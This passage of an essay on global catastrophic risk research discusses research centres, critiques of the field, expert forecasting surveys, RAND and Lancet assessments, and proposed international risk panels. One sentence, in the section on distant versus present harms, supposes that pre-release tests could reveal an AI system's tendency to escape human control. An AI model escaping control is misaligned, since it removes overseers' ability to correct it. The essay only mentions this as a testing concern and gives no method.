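S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The degree took its first students that October. Amadae was still director in May 2026, although the post had originally been advertised for one year. CSER was also recruiting an assistant professor to teach on the course, with funding for only three years at first, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor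 in Global Risk and Resilience*.

Teaching makes CSER more secure in the university. A degree brings in fees every year, while a research grant runs out, and a university can't easily close a centre when students are halfway through a course. The degree also trains people who may later work on these risks in government. But the new assistant professor will have to spend time designing courses, supervising students and marking their work. Bostrom spared his researchers at FHI these duties so that they could think.

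In May 2026 CSER and the University of Helsinki launched a free textbook and an open course on nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines, here's what you need to know*, Amadae argues that Britain's acquisition of American B61-12 bombs may violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers at a university centre can give opinions that an academy committee may not, but governments that disagree may trust the centre less as a neutral judge of the facts.

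### Other ways to build a centre

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is an independent think tank, founded in the United States in 2011 by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett. It belongs to no university, so no faculty can stop it from hiring, but it also has no university to lend it money or prestige. Its central idea is to study all the risks together and ask what would reduce them most. Baum and Barrett compare possible actions with a simple formula:

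cost-effectiveness = (chance of catastrophe without the action − chance with it) / cost

Baum and Barrett treat the choice between programmes to reduce catastrophic risk as a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that will fit into a limited space, because the programme that achieves the most per dollar isn't always the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose that a $1 million programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, and a $100 million programme cuts it by 1 in 2 million. The cheaper one achieves twice as much per dollar, but a government with exactly $100 million can't afford both and should choose the more expensive one, which cuts the risk by 50 times as much. The calculation is easy once someone has estimated how much each programme would reduce the risk.

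GCRI has tried to do this for nuclear war. In 2018 it published a model of the probability of nuclear war, covering 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban Missile Crisis. The institute is still active, and in August 2026 it published a report on how armed forces raise and lower catastrophic risks.

B. John Garrick, who founded the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences at UCLA, was an engineer who had worked on ways to calculate how nuclear power plants might fail. The institute held a colloquium on catastrophic risk. Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, which began in 2019, concentrated on students, and one of its training programmes for AI safety researchers became an independent organisation. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, founded by the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, combines research with teaching. These centres cost less to start than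 FHI or CSER did because they can use staff whom a university already employs, but those staff usually have other duties.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute mainly aimed to persuade academics to study how to do the most good. It held 20 workshops and trained young economists, who went on to universities including Chicago, Stanford and MIT. Its unexplained closure in 2025 is little evidence of whether this approach works, and its influence may continue through the people it trained.

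### Few donors and one idea of a good future

The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER. They argued that the most influential work on existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that humanity should use technology to become something greater, that a world with more happy lives is better, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. Few people hold all three, and Cremer and Kemp thought it wrong for such a small group to decide which risks everyone else should run.

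These beliefs can change the answer to a practical question. Baum and Barrett describe a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the second option saves 0.8 expected lives, so the first is slightly better. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If they count equally, the second option saves a million expected lives (10^16 × 10^-10). Baum and Barrett doubt that even the larger figure settles the matter, because saving one person can also have very long-lasting effects.

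Cremer and Kemp also objected to the standard definition of existential risk. Because the definition includes the loss of humanity's potential, a peaceful society that never developed advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. They wanted researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the question of which future is best. They feared that governments could use talk of extinction to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance, and proposed giving the public more say over how to respond to the risks.

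In an online post about the paper, Cremer wrote that senior researchers had privately worried that criticising leading figures would cost people their funding. The worry was understandable. In *Averting Global Catastrophe*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Patrick and Evanoff call effective altruism the field's "shared intellectual and financial backbone".

Donors can narrow a field without threatening anybody, even while honestly believing that they are funding the best applicants. Suppose that half of the applicants share a donor's values, and that the donor funds 60% of those applicants and 30% of the others. Two-thirds of the people it funds will then share its values. If the next group of applicants resembles the funded group and the donor chooses in the same way, the share rises to four-fifths.

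Fear of losing money does not prove that a donor would have withdrawn it. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for CSER praises *Climate Endgame*, a paper Kemp led that came out the year after *Democratising Risk*. This suggests that his earlier criticism did not make him unwelcome to every donor, although *Climate Endgame* criticised climate research and not donors. A researcher without a job at an established centre might have had more to lose.

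Defenders of the field can also point to disagreement within it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, published papers there arguing that other researchers had exaggerated the value of reducing existential risk. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by his colleague Teruji Thomas, challenges the argument by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom about the missing record of past disasters. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which mainly counts the people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, governments don't need to accept the three beliefs before they act.

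This last reply seems strong on policy but weaker on research. A government can pay for better vaccines to protect people alive today. But the three beliefs may still affect which dangers researchers study first, and a small set of donors still decides which researchers get paid. The institute that published much of this internal criticism has also closed.

### Do distant dangers distract from present ones?

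Other critics object to the field's choice of subject. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They also argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps those companies by making their products sound impressive and drawing attention away from their conduct.

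Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in a study published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only public opinion. Foundations have fixed budgets and students have to choose between careers, so work on distant risks could still draw money and talent away from work on present ones.

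In a 2018 paper, Baum called for the two groups to work together on AI, since both want to make companies more careful. If a law required companies to test their systems before release, the tests could reveal both a bias against some job applicants and a tendency to escape human control. The groups will still disagree over which tests matter more when there is not time for both kinds.

### Changes since 2021

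CSER has moved some way towards what Cremer and Kemp wanted. Under a second Templeton grant, described in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, its researchers developed policy proposals with the people who would use them. Another researcher on the project studied which ways of explaining global risks lead people to act. Working with officials brings in people who may not share the researchers' values, though it does not give the public a vote.

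Researchers have also begun to study their own field. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Kemp, reviewed it by analysing its publications. Such reviews can show whether researchers mostly cite one another and which countries they come from, so others can check complaints about the field's narrowness against data.

The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's companies in 2022 showed the risk of depending on a few rich donors. CSER has since gained income from teaching, but much of the field still relies on private donors with links to effective altruism or the technology industry. Governments could widen the range of funders, but they would bring their own interests, as the NNSA did to the study of nuclear winter.

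Baum (2026) has gone further than CSER in rethinking how experts should work. He now believes his own career contributed to the decline of American democracy, because experts who advise officials directly leave out ordinary citizens. He wants researchers to help citizens organise and press for better policies, as campaigners for nuclear arms control did in the 1980s. He accepts that public campaigns can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power.

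## Assessments that compare all the risks, 2008 to 2026

Comparing an asteroid impact with a pandemic requires measuring both in the same units. Volcanologists report how often eruptions of a certain size occur, and climate scientists report how much warming follows from a certain amount of carbon dioxide, so a government can't use these figures alone to decide which danger to spend more money on. Some researchers have created a common measure by asking people how likely each danger is to kill a certain number of people by a certain date. RAND, working for the US government, described six hazards under the same headings but mostly avoided a common numerical measure. A commission convened by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, counted years of healthy life.

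### The Oxford survey of 2008

At its conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, FHI asked participants how likely various dangers were to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median answer for extinction from all causes was 19%. By cause, the median was 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

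People still quote these figures, although Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the survey, advised readers to treat them with caution. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, so they were probably more worried than most experts. They also did not get to hear one another's reasons before answering, and had no reward for answering well.

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some people may have meant zero, and this choice could affect the median. Suppose that seven people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and four leave the question blank. The median of the seven answers is 5%, but it falls to 2% if the blanks count as zeros.

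### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next mixed the teams, and finally showed each team another team's reasoning.

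Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. For example, organisers can check superforecasters' guesses of the experts' median answer as soon as the experts have answered. This rewards people for understanding the other group's reasons but not for being right about the risk, because if everyone shares a mistake, whoever predicts that mistake most accurately scores best. The tournament paid bonuses both for these predictions and for persuasive explanations.

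The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
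| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* concluded that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measuring the gap in percentage points. The ratios for extinction are nearly the same, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for germs and nuclear weapons, so the experts may have been more pessimistic in general, and not only about AI.

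A 0.4% chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 32 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance comes to 240 million. An official who accepted even the lower figure would have good reason to spend more on AI safety than most governments did in 2022.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

The tournament gave the two groups four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. The researchers suggest that people may look mainly for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

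Under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, several participants gave more ordinary explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the original argument by the time they arrived. Another wanted to discuss the assumptions behind a forecast by phone instead of leaving written comments. According to another reader of the full report, about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters gave up. A better format might have changed more minds, but when FRI tried a smaller discussion of AI risk in 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical and 11 who were concerned, the two groups' views also ended far apart.

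The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists with no connection to the movement might have given different answers, but excluding its members would have removed many of the people who had thought hardest about the subject.

The wording of the questions may have mattered even more. When FRI asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the team was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among people used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker among superforecasters would turn their 0.4% estimate for extinction by AI into 1 in 250,000.

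### Who has been right so far?

By 2025 the organisers could check forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts who answered questions in their own field. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical forecaster's, but still no better than extending the trend.

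The success of the simple rules is very weak evidence of an ability to foresee a catastrophe. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, and a rule that always predicts no change will be right about catastrophes every year until one occurs.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

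The experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.6 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, so being closer than the superforecasters on AI progress doesn't necessarily mean they are more reliable about AI catastrophe.

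FRI found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including some about the use of nuclear weapons and the arrival of human-level AI.

### The MIT study, and numbers that do not line up

In 2026 researchers at MIT used the Delphi method to assess risks from AI alone. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, as the study defined it, by 2030.

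The MIT study's estimates sound far more alarming than anything in the tournament. If the tournament experts' 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years, the chance in any four-year period would be about 0.7%. The experts in the MIT study gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks over a similar period. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Few people would accept such a figure for the death of a tenth of humanity. The risks must overlap a great deal, or the MIT study's experts were thinking of much smaller disasters.

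| | Oxford survey | Persuasion Tournament | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2008 | 2022 | 2026 |
| People asked | Conference participants | Experts and superforecasters | 272 experts |
| Discussion | None before answering | Four months in teams | Delphi rounds |
| Worst outcome or threshold | Extinction | A tenth of humanity killed, or extinction | The study's own definition of catastrophe |
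| Deadline | 2100 | 2100 | 2030 |
| Result for AI | 5% | 12% or 2.1% for catastrophe; 3% or 0.4% for extinction | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

A graph of these results would mostly show changes in the questions and the people answering them, rather than changes in fear of AI over 18 years. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public. The MIT experts had seen four more years of progress, so part of any difference may be a sensible response to new evidence. Isolating that part would require putting the same questions, with the same definitions, to similar people again.

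The surveys also categorise risks differently. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, a survey could count the event under AI, under engineered pandemics or under both. Two surveys that classify such events differently can give different estimates of the risk from AI even when all their respondents expect the same future.

### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 requires the US government to assess global catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must consult 16 sets of officials, including those at NASA and the Treasury and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The resulting report goes to four committees of Congress.

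The law requires an estimate for each of the most worrying threats, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately "where reasonably feasible and credible". It also requires an estimate of the total risk from all threats over the next 30 years, with no such exception. The total is harder to estimate because it depends on a probability for every important threat and a view of how the threats affect one another.

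An expert can't simply use a formula to combine the estimates for individual threats, because the threats may not be independent. A war might make a pandemic more likely, and the same tensions between countries might make both worse. If two threats each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in 30 years and are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%. If the two catastrophes always came together, that chance would be only 5%.

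The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to do the assessment. RAND announced the results in its newsletter of 31 October 2024, ten months after the government's first report was due. Willis and colleagues do not list the total estimate among the tasks. Their study is an input to the government's work and does not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

### Six hazards without a common scale

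RAND's team searched databases for published, unclassified research on six hazards. It did not run a survey or an elicitation. For each hazard, the researchers described how a catastrophe might unfold and how it would affect human life, ecosystems, societies and people's capabilities. The table gives some of the results.

| Hazard | Likelihood reported | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Steady or falling |
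| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely; more than 4 °C under 1% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Rising |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Apparently rising, by an unclear amount |

The study concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing. Human activity caused all the increases, which supports FHI's view that the dangers people create are now greater than the natural ones. But it is much easier to establish whether a risk is rising than how large it is, and nobody can rank the six risks from the table. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2% and the chance of a large asteroid impact is about 3 in a million. A government can therefore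 safely rank supereruptions above asteroid impacts, but it has no comparable way to rank AI.

Willis and colleagues also doubted that structured elicitation would help with very new or poorly understood risks, and would have had little confidence in a probability for such a risk, whoever supplied it. The Persuasion Tournament gives this view some support, because after four months of work two capable groups still gave answers that differed by a factor of eight. It also shows that people can measure how much they disagree, whereas RAND's term "deeply uncertain" does not indicate the size of a disagreement.

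RAND's alternative was to trace how each hazard leads to its worst effects and look for places to interrupt that path. Its example is a large solar storm, which could disable electricity grids. Grid operators might install systems that cut the power safely when a warning arrives and store spare transformers, which take a long time to make. Governments might keep reserves of food for the blackout. Planners can list these measures without knowing how likely a storm is, but they need at least a rough estimate to decide how many transformers to buy.

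The researchers used the same approach for all six hazards, but the resulting lists were very different. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, which leaves warnings, evacuation and some untested ideas for protecting the climate. For AI, they listed several ways to make a disaster less likely, including a pause in development until safety rules are ready. They wrote that no response or recovery measures were applicable, because nobody knows what an AI disaster would look like.

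RAND advised governments to make detailed plans for risks with adequate evidence and to fund research on the others. This is a sensible way to avoid useless plans, but it could leave the newest dangers without a plan for longest, because evidence about them arrives late. RAND partly addressed this problem by telling governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research will never resolve.

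### What the government has to do next

The law also requires officials to add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. They must assume that the disaster has destroyed several kinds of infrastructure, such as power and water, that state governments barely function and that the armed forces are busy elsewhere. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its addition, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

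The U.S. Code sets no deadline for the strategy, so the later deadlines start only when officials finish it. The law requires officials to report to Congress but not to publish the reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the work has gone. The only new power it gives the Secretary is to coordinate the assessment and the reports.

FEMA has reported staff losses and shortages of money for disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump finished its recommendations for reforming the agency. Both the recommendations and a bill before Congress would have the states do more. This fits badly with a law that tells planners to assume the states have stopped functioning, though it may work for floods and storms.

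### The Lancet commission counts healthy years

In December 2022, *The Lancet* announced a commission on threats to health during the rest of the century. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, who then ran the UN's population agency, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington (IHME, 2022). IHME estimates how much illness and early death each disease causes worldwide. The commission had 35 members. It launched its findings on 11 October 2026, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

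The commission compared threats using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It screened more than 300 threats. To make the list, a threat generally had to cause more than a billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, and there had to be some practical way to reduce it. The final list has 17 threats in two tiers.

The upper tier contains nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, the two threats that the commission thought could cause human extinction. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future* reports that the commission considered both unlikely. The commission's main concerns were famine after a nuclear war and biological weapons developed with AI.

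The other 15 include climate change, conventional war, natural pandemics, drug-resistant infections, smoking, obesity, poor mental health, income inequality and high blood pressure, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, published before the launch, describes the list as 16 factors "plus hypertension" (high blood pressure).

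### How high blood pressure joined nuclear war

A threshold of one billion DALYs over 75 years averages about 13 million a year for the whole world. A disease that kills 1 million people a year, each 20 years early, takes away 20 million healthy years annually and 1.5 billion by 2100. Even a familiar disease with a steady death toll would therefore pass the threshold.

A rare disaster has to meet the threshold differently, through its expected loss. If a nuclear war killed 2 billion people who each had 40 healthy years left, the loss would be 80 billion DALYs. With a 1% chance of such a war by 2100, the expected loss is 0.8 billion, and with a 2% chance it is 1.6 billion. Nobody knows the actual probability, so by this calculation nuclear war might be above or below the threshold.

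Asteroids are probably missing from the commission's list because, by the same arithmetic, their expected harm is too small. RAND's figure for a large impact, once in 10 million years, gives a chance of 7.5 in a million over 75 years. If everyone alive has 40 healthy years left, an impact that killed all 8 billion people would cause a loss of 320 billion DALYs. The expected loss is therefore 2.4 million DALYs, about 400 times too small to qualify. A supereruption, at about 0.5% over the same period, would have to kill some 5 billion people to qualify. Most researchers who study global catastrophes would include both hazards in their lists and exclude high blood pressure.

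RAND had kept heart disease off its list by requiring a global catastrophe to be new or sudden. The commission has now put the main cause of many heart attacks and strokes on a list of catastrophic threats. The lists differ because RAND was looking for events that could bring down a civilisation, while the commission was looking for large amounts of suffering that governments could prevent, not because the two groups disagree about the number of deaths.

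### Is one list useful?

According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, an editorial in *The Lancet* defended the project by saying it aimed to prompt action, not to rank the threats. Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist on the commission, said the report should help governments see where action would do most good. There is a good case for this, because a health minister can act on high blood pressure next year with cheap drugs, and a person who dies of a stroke loses as much as a person who dies in a pandemic. People who study global catastrophes sometimes pay little attention to deaths from familiar causes, but they can't do that if they count healthy years.

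But readers will compare figures given in the same unit, whatever the editorial's purpose. CNN reports that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, roughly as many as obesity. The obesity estimate draws on measurements of weight and disease in many countries, while the AI estimate concerns an event that has never happened on a global scale. The commission said that the forecasters it worked with disagreed widely.

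The AI figure must reflect either a smaller disaster or a low probability, because extinction would cause a loss of about 320 billion DALYs on the assumptions above. If extinction were the only outcome that counted, the 3% probability that the tournament's experts gave to AI would produce an expected loss of 9.6 billion DALYs, and the superforecasters' 0.4% would produce 1.3 billion. A single figure doesn't show that difference, and a slightly more sceptical panel could have put AI below the threshold. DALYs also leave out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, which matters a great deal, but only to people who accept Parfit's argument.

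Different assumptions could also take threats near the threshold off the list. The commission estimated that holding global warming to about 1.8 °C instead of 4.4 °C would save 1.89 billion healthy years, but RAND put the chance of exceeding 4 °C below 1%. If a likelier amount of warming did half as much extra damage, the saving would be about 0.9 billion, which is under the threshold. Climate change would still be a serious problem, but a list with a fixed cut-off could lead a government to conclude otherwise. The estimate for cuts in international health aid, up to 1.5 billion healthy years, is also close enough to the threshold that a modest change in assumptions could take it below.

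Adding up the 17 figures would also be a mistake, because they overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, and poverty and poor education make both more common, so one early death from a stroke could appear under all four headings. The commission stressed that the threats are connected, which is a good reason to tackle them together but makes it harder to estimate how much health the world would gain by dealing with any one of them.

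Murray, a co-chair of the commission, directs the institute whose data it relied on. That institute specialises in the diseases and habits that make up much of the list. The commission probably could not have avoided relying on it, since few organisations have comparable data for 204 countries and territories. But the connection may help explain why the commission chose a unit that suits common illnesses so well. Other groups could test the result by repeating the exercise with a measure of social collapse instead of DALYs.

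## Proposed international panels on catastrophic risks and pandemics

No permanent international body assesses all global catastrophic risks together. When Rhodes and Kemp mapped existing arrangements in 2019, they found separate treaties and agencies with very unequal resources. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million, while the support office for the ban on biological weapons had three staff.

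*Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres's 2021 plan for reforming the UN, proposed a regular UN report on global risks. In September 2024, governments adopted a declaration on future generations and the Pact for the Future, which promised a stronger response to shocks that affect many countries at once. Neither document created a standing panel of scientists to compare the risks, though the General Assembly has set up panels on single subjects, including nuclear war and AI.

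### A panel for every catastrophe

Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, set out the fullest design for such a body. It would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. This threshold excludes the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity, and the Black Death, which killed about 13%. The closest precedent they offer is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago. Some studies suggest that only a few thousand people survived it, though the evidence is very uncertain.

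The General Assembly would create the panel, and each participating country would send one delegate to represent it both politically and scientifically. The delegates would meet briefly every year and hold a longer meeting every five years to elect the panel's leaders and review its rules. They would vote remotely between meetings so that reports would not have to wait.

Two working groups would write the reports. One would assess specific dangers, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and very large volcanic eruptions. The other would study questions common to all of them, including how to forecast rare events, how one disaster sets off another and how to value benefits to future people. As in the climate panel, the authors would be volunteers who review published research rather than do their own. The rich countries on each group's board would fund its five to ten paid staff, which could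 give those countries extra influence, as in the climate panel.

Unlike the climate panel's authors, the proposed panel's would not need to agree. They would report where experts agree and where they differ, including outcomes that most experts think unlikely. Suppose that 12 authors estimate the yearly chance that an engineered virus will cause civilisation to collapse. Eight say 1 in 100,000 and four say 1 in 5,000. A committee that needed a joint statement might call the event very unlikely, because all 12 could agree to that wording. The proposed panel would publish both estimates and the reasons for them, so a minister would learn that a third of the authors thought the risk was 20 times higher than the others did.

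The panel would also recommend policies, including ones that nobody has tried, whereas the climate panel avoids telling governments what to do.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose the first working group wants a report on engineered pandemics. Its five-member board proposes the topic, and the delegates have a month to vote. The work goes ahead if 90% of those who vote agree.

The board then chooses two leaders. One must be a social scientist and the other a natural scientist or technical expert. One must also come from a developing economy and the other from a developed one. The leaders recruit a task force, which meets two to four times and produces a draft in about a year.

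An independent review monitor sends the draft to outside experts and passes their comments to the authors anonymously. The authors must respond to the comments, which the panel later publishes online without attributing them to individual reviewers. After several months of review, the authors revise the draft. The two leaders write a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, which contains the recommendations.

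Delegates then have two months to comment and to vote yes or no on each recommendation. The authors don't have to answer the comments, but they see the vote results. If only 68% of delegates favour licensing machines that make DNA, for example, the authors know that recommendation will fail in the final round unless they change it or win more support.

In the final round, delegates vote on whether the findings as a whole fairly present current knowledge. They vote on the technical summary section by section and on the summary for policymakers line by line. Every vote requires 90% approval, so the findings are easier to approve than the recommendations only because a government can't remove individual sentences from them. A delegate who dislikes one estimate in a 300-page report has to accept it or reject the entire report.

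All this would take about two years. The climate panel's report on cities will take about as long from the authors' first meeting to approval, so the new panel would not write reports faster. Its reports might still be more up to date, because it would publish each one when it was ready instead of waiting for the end of a cycle. In the third year of each cycle, the working group's board would start to draft a summary of all the group's reports, which delegates would approve line by line the following year.

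The 90% rule would prevent one or two governments from blocking a report, as they can when a panel requires consensus. But if 193 delegates voted, 20 could still block it, and nuclear-armed states and their allies could easily reach that number. The result can also depend on how abstentions are counted. In the General Assembly's vote for the panel on nuclear war, 136 states voted in favour, 3 voted against and 29 abstained. Support was 98% if abstentions are excluded but 81% if they are included, which would have been too low to create the panel under a 90% rule. Under the proposal, a delegate who misses the vote on a new topic counts on neither side, but the rule for the final round is less clear.

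The line-by-line vote also threatens the proposal's best feature. If 98% of the lines in a 200-line summary pass, only four are lost, but those four would probably cover the most extreme outcomes or dangers that particular governments create. The full findings would still show the disagreement among the authors, but few ministers would read them. Bressler and Alstott could avoid this by having delegates endorse the summary, too, as a whole, though governments might then feel less bound by it.

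### Would it make catastrophe a party issue?

A critic of the proposal objected that a panel modelled on the climate panel could make catastrophic risk as politically divisive as climate change. The climate panel became prominent when governments were keen to cooperate, but many voters now resent international experts. Reducing some of these risks requires difficult measures, such as limits on AI, which need broad public support. Campaigners may lose some of that support if they present such measures as the advice of a UN panel. The critic thought efforts led by individual countries would be safer.

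One of the proposal's authors replied that the climate panel had not caused the divisions over climate. In his experience, opponents of climate policy often say that they accept the panel's main findings, because they don't want to seem unreasonable. He also saw no conflict with national reports, since the United States has produced its own climate assessments alongside the international ones. Supporters added that the biodiversity panel, a similar body that governments founded in 2012, had not divided people. The critic answered that hardly anyone in American politics cares enough about biodiversity to fight over it.

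Later events give the critic some support. *EU backs 'science-based multilateralism' at chemical pollution forum* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that the January 2026 order withdrawing the United States from the climate panel also covered the biodiversity panel. The order covered 66 international organisations in all, so a panel can evidently become a target without any public dispute over its subject. But this does not show that either panel turned voters against action, which was the more serious part of the objection.

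### The pandemic panel that governments left out

The idea of an intergovernmental panel on pandemics gained support after COVID-19 appeared. A workshop held by the biodiversity panel endorsed it in 2020, as did an expert group working for the G20, a club of large economies, in 2021. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments might create one.

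The World Health Organization (WHO) already has several advisory groups on epidemics, but most have only 10 to 30 members. Carlson and colleagues also think that such bodies focus too much on what mattered in the last outbreak. COVID-19 drew attention to wildlife and unequal access to vaccines, but the history of HIV suggests that the next pandemic could spread through sex. Influenza, which has caused more modern pandemics than any other pathogen, raises questions about how people farm animals. A panel with hundreds of authors could consider all of these issues and assess how often low-probability, high-impact epidemics occur.

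Early in the negotiations on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed that the treaty create such a panel. The proposal disappeared from the drafts after the sixth negotiating session, and governments adopted the agreement in May 2025 without it. They could still set up a panel by a separate agreement, as they did for biodiversity, or through the UN, as they did for climate.

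If the panel followed those models, it would face the same trade-off between influence and independence that Carlson and colleagues describe for the climate panel. The trade-off could be especially hard for a pandemic panel. A frank report on COVID-19 would have to discuss political failures, and governments may not want to create a body that can challenge their decisions.

Funding should be a smaller obstacle than speed, since the climate and biodiversity panels each run on roughly $7 million a year. A panel that followed the climate panel's process might not publish its first assessment until the late 2030s. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the chance that one would start during a 12-year wait is 22% (1 − 0.98^12). Carlson and colleagues therefore suggest publishing short surveys early and working with WHO groups that can update their advice more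 quickly.

### Drug resistance and chemicals

Governments have agreed to create two newer panels. The founders of both faced the same choice over how much control to give governments, although neither panel deals with a sudden disaster that might kill a tenth of humanity.

For more than a decade, researchers have called for a panel on antimicrobial resistance, which makes infections harder to treat with existing drugs. A UN coordination group recommended one in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. In September 2024 governments invited four international organisations responsible for human health, animal health, farming and the environment to establish the panel in 2025. The four organisations wrote the founding documents and consulted governments on the drafts.

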